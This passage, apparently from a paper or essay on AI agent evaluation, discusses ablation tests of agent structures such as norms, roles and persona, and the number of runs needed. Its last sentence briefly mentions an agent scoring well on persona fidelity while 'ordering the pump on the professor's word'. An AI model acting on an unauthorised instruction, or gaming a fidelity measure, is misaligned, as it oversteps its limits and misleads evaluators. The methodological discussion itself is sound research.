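The structures may also overlap. Suppose the full agent handles 90% of cases correctly, and 88% if either its norms or its roles are removed. Each structure seems to add only two points. But if the agent scores 60% with both removed, they add 30 points together, because either one alone prevents most of the errors that the two prevent together. Four structures give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, few enough to test them all. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% takes about 200 runs of each version under the usual statistical standards, so a full test would need around 3,200 runs to compare any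 two combinations this precisely.

Experimenters could also replace the persona with a bare role label while keeping the other structures, which would test Gürcan and Challenger's claim that personas are a necessary foundation. The result should not depend on fidelity to the persona, one of their proposed measures, because an agent described as "reliable" could score well on it by ordering the pump on the professor's word.
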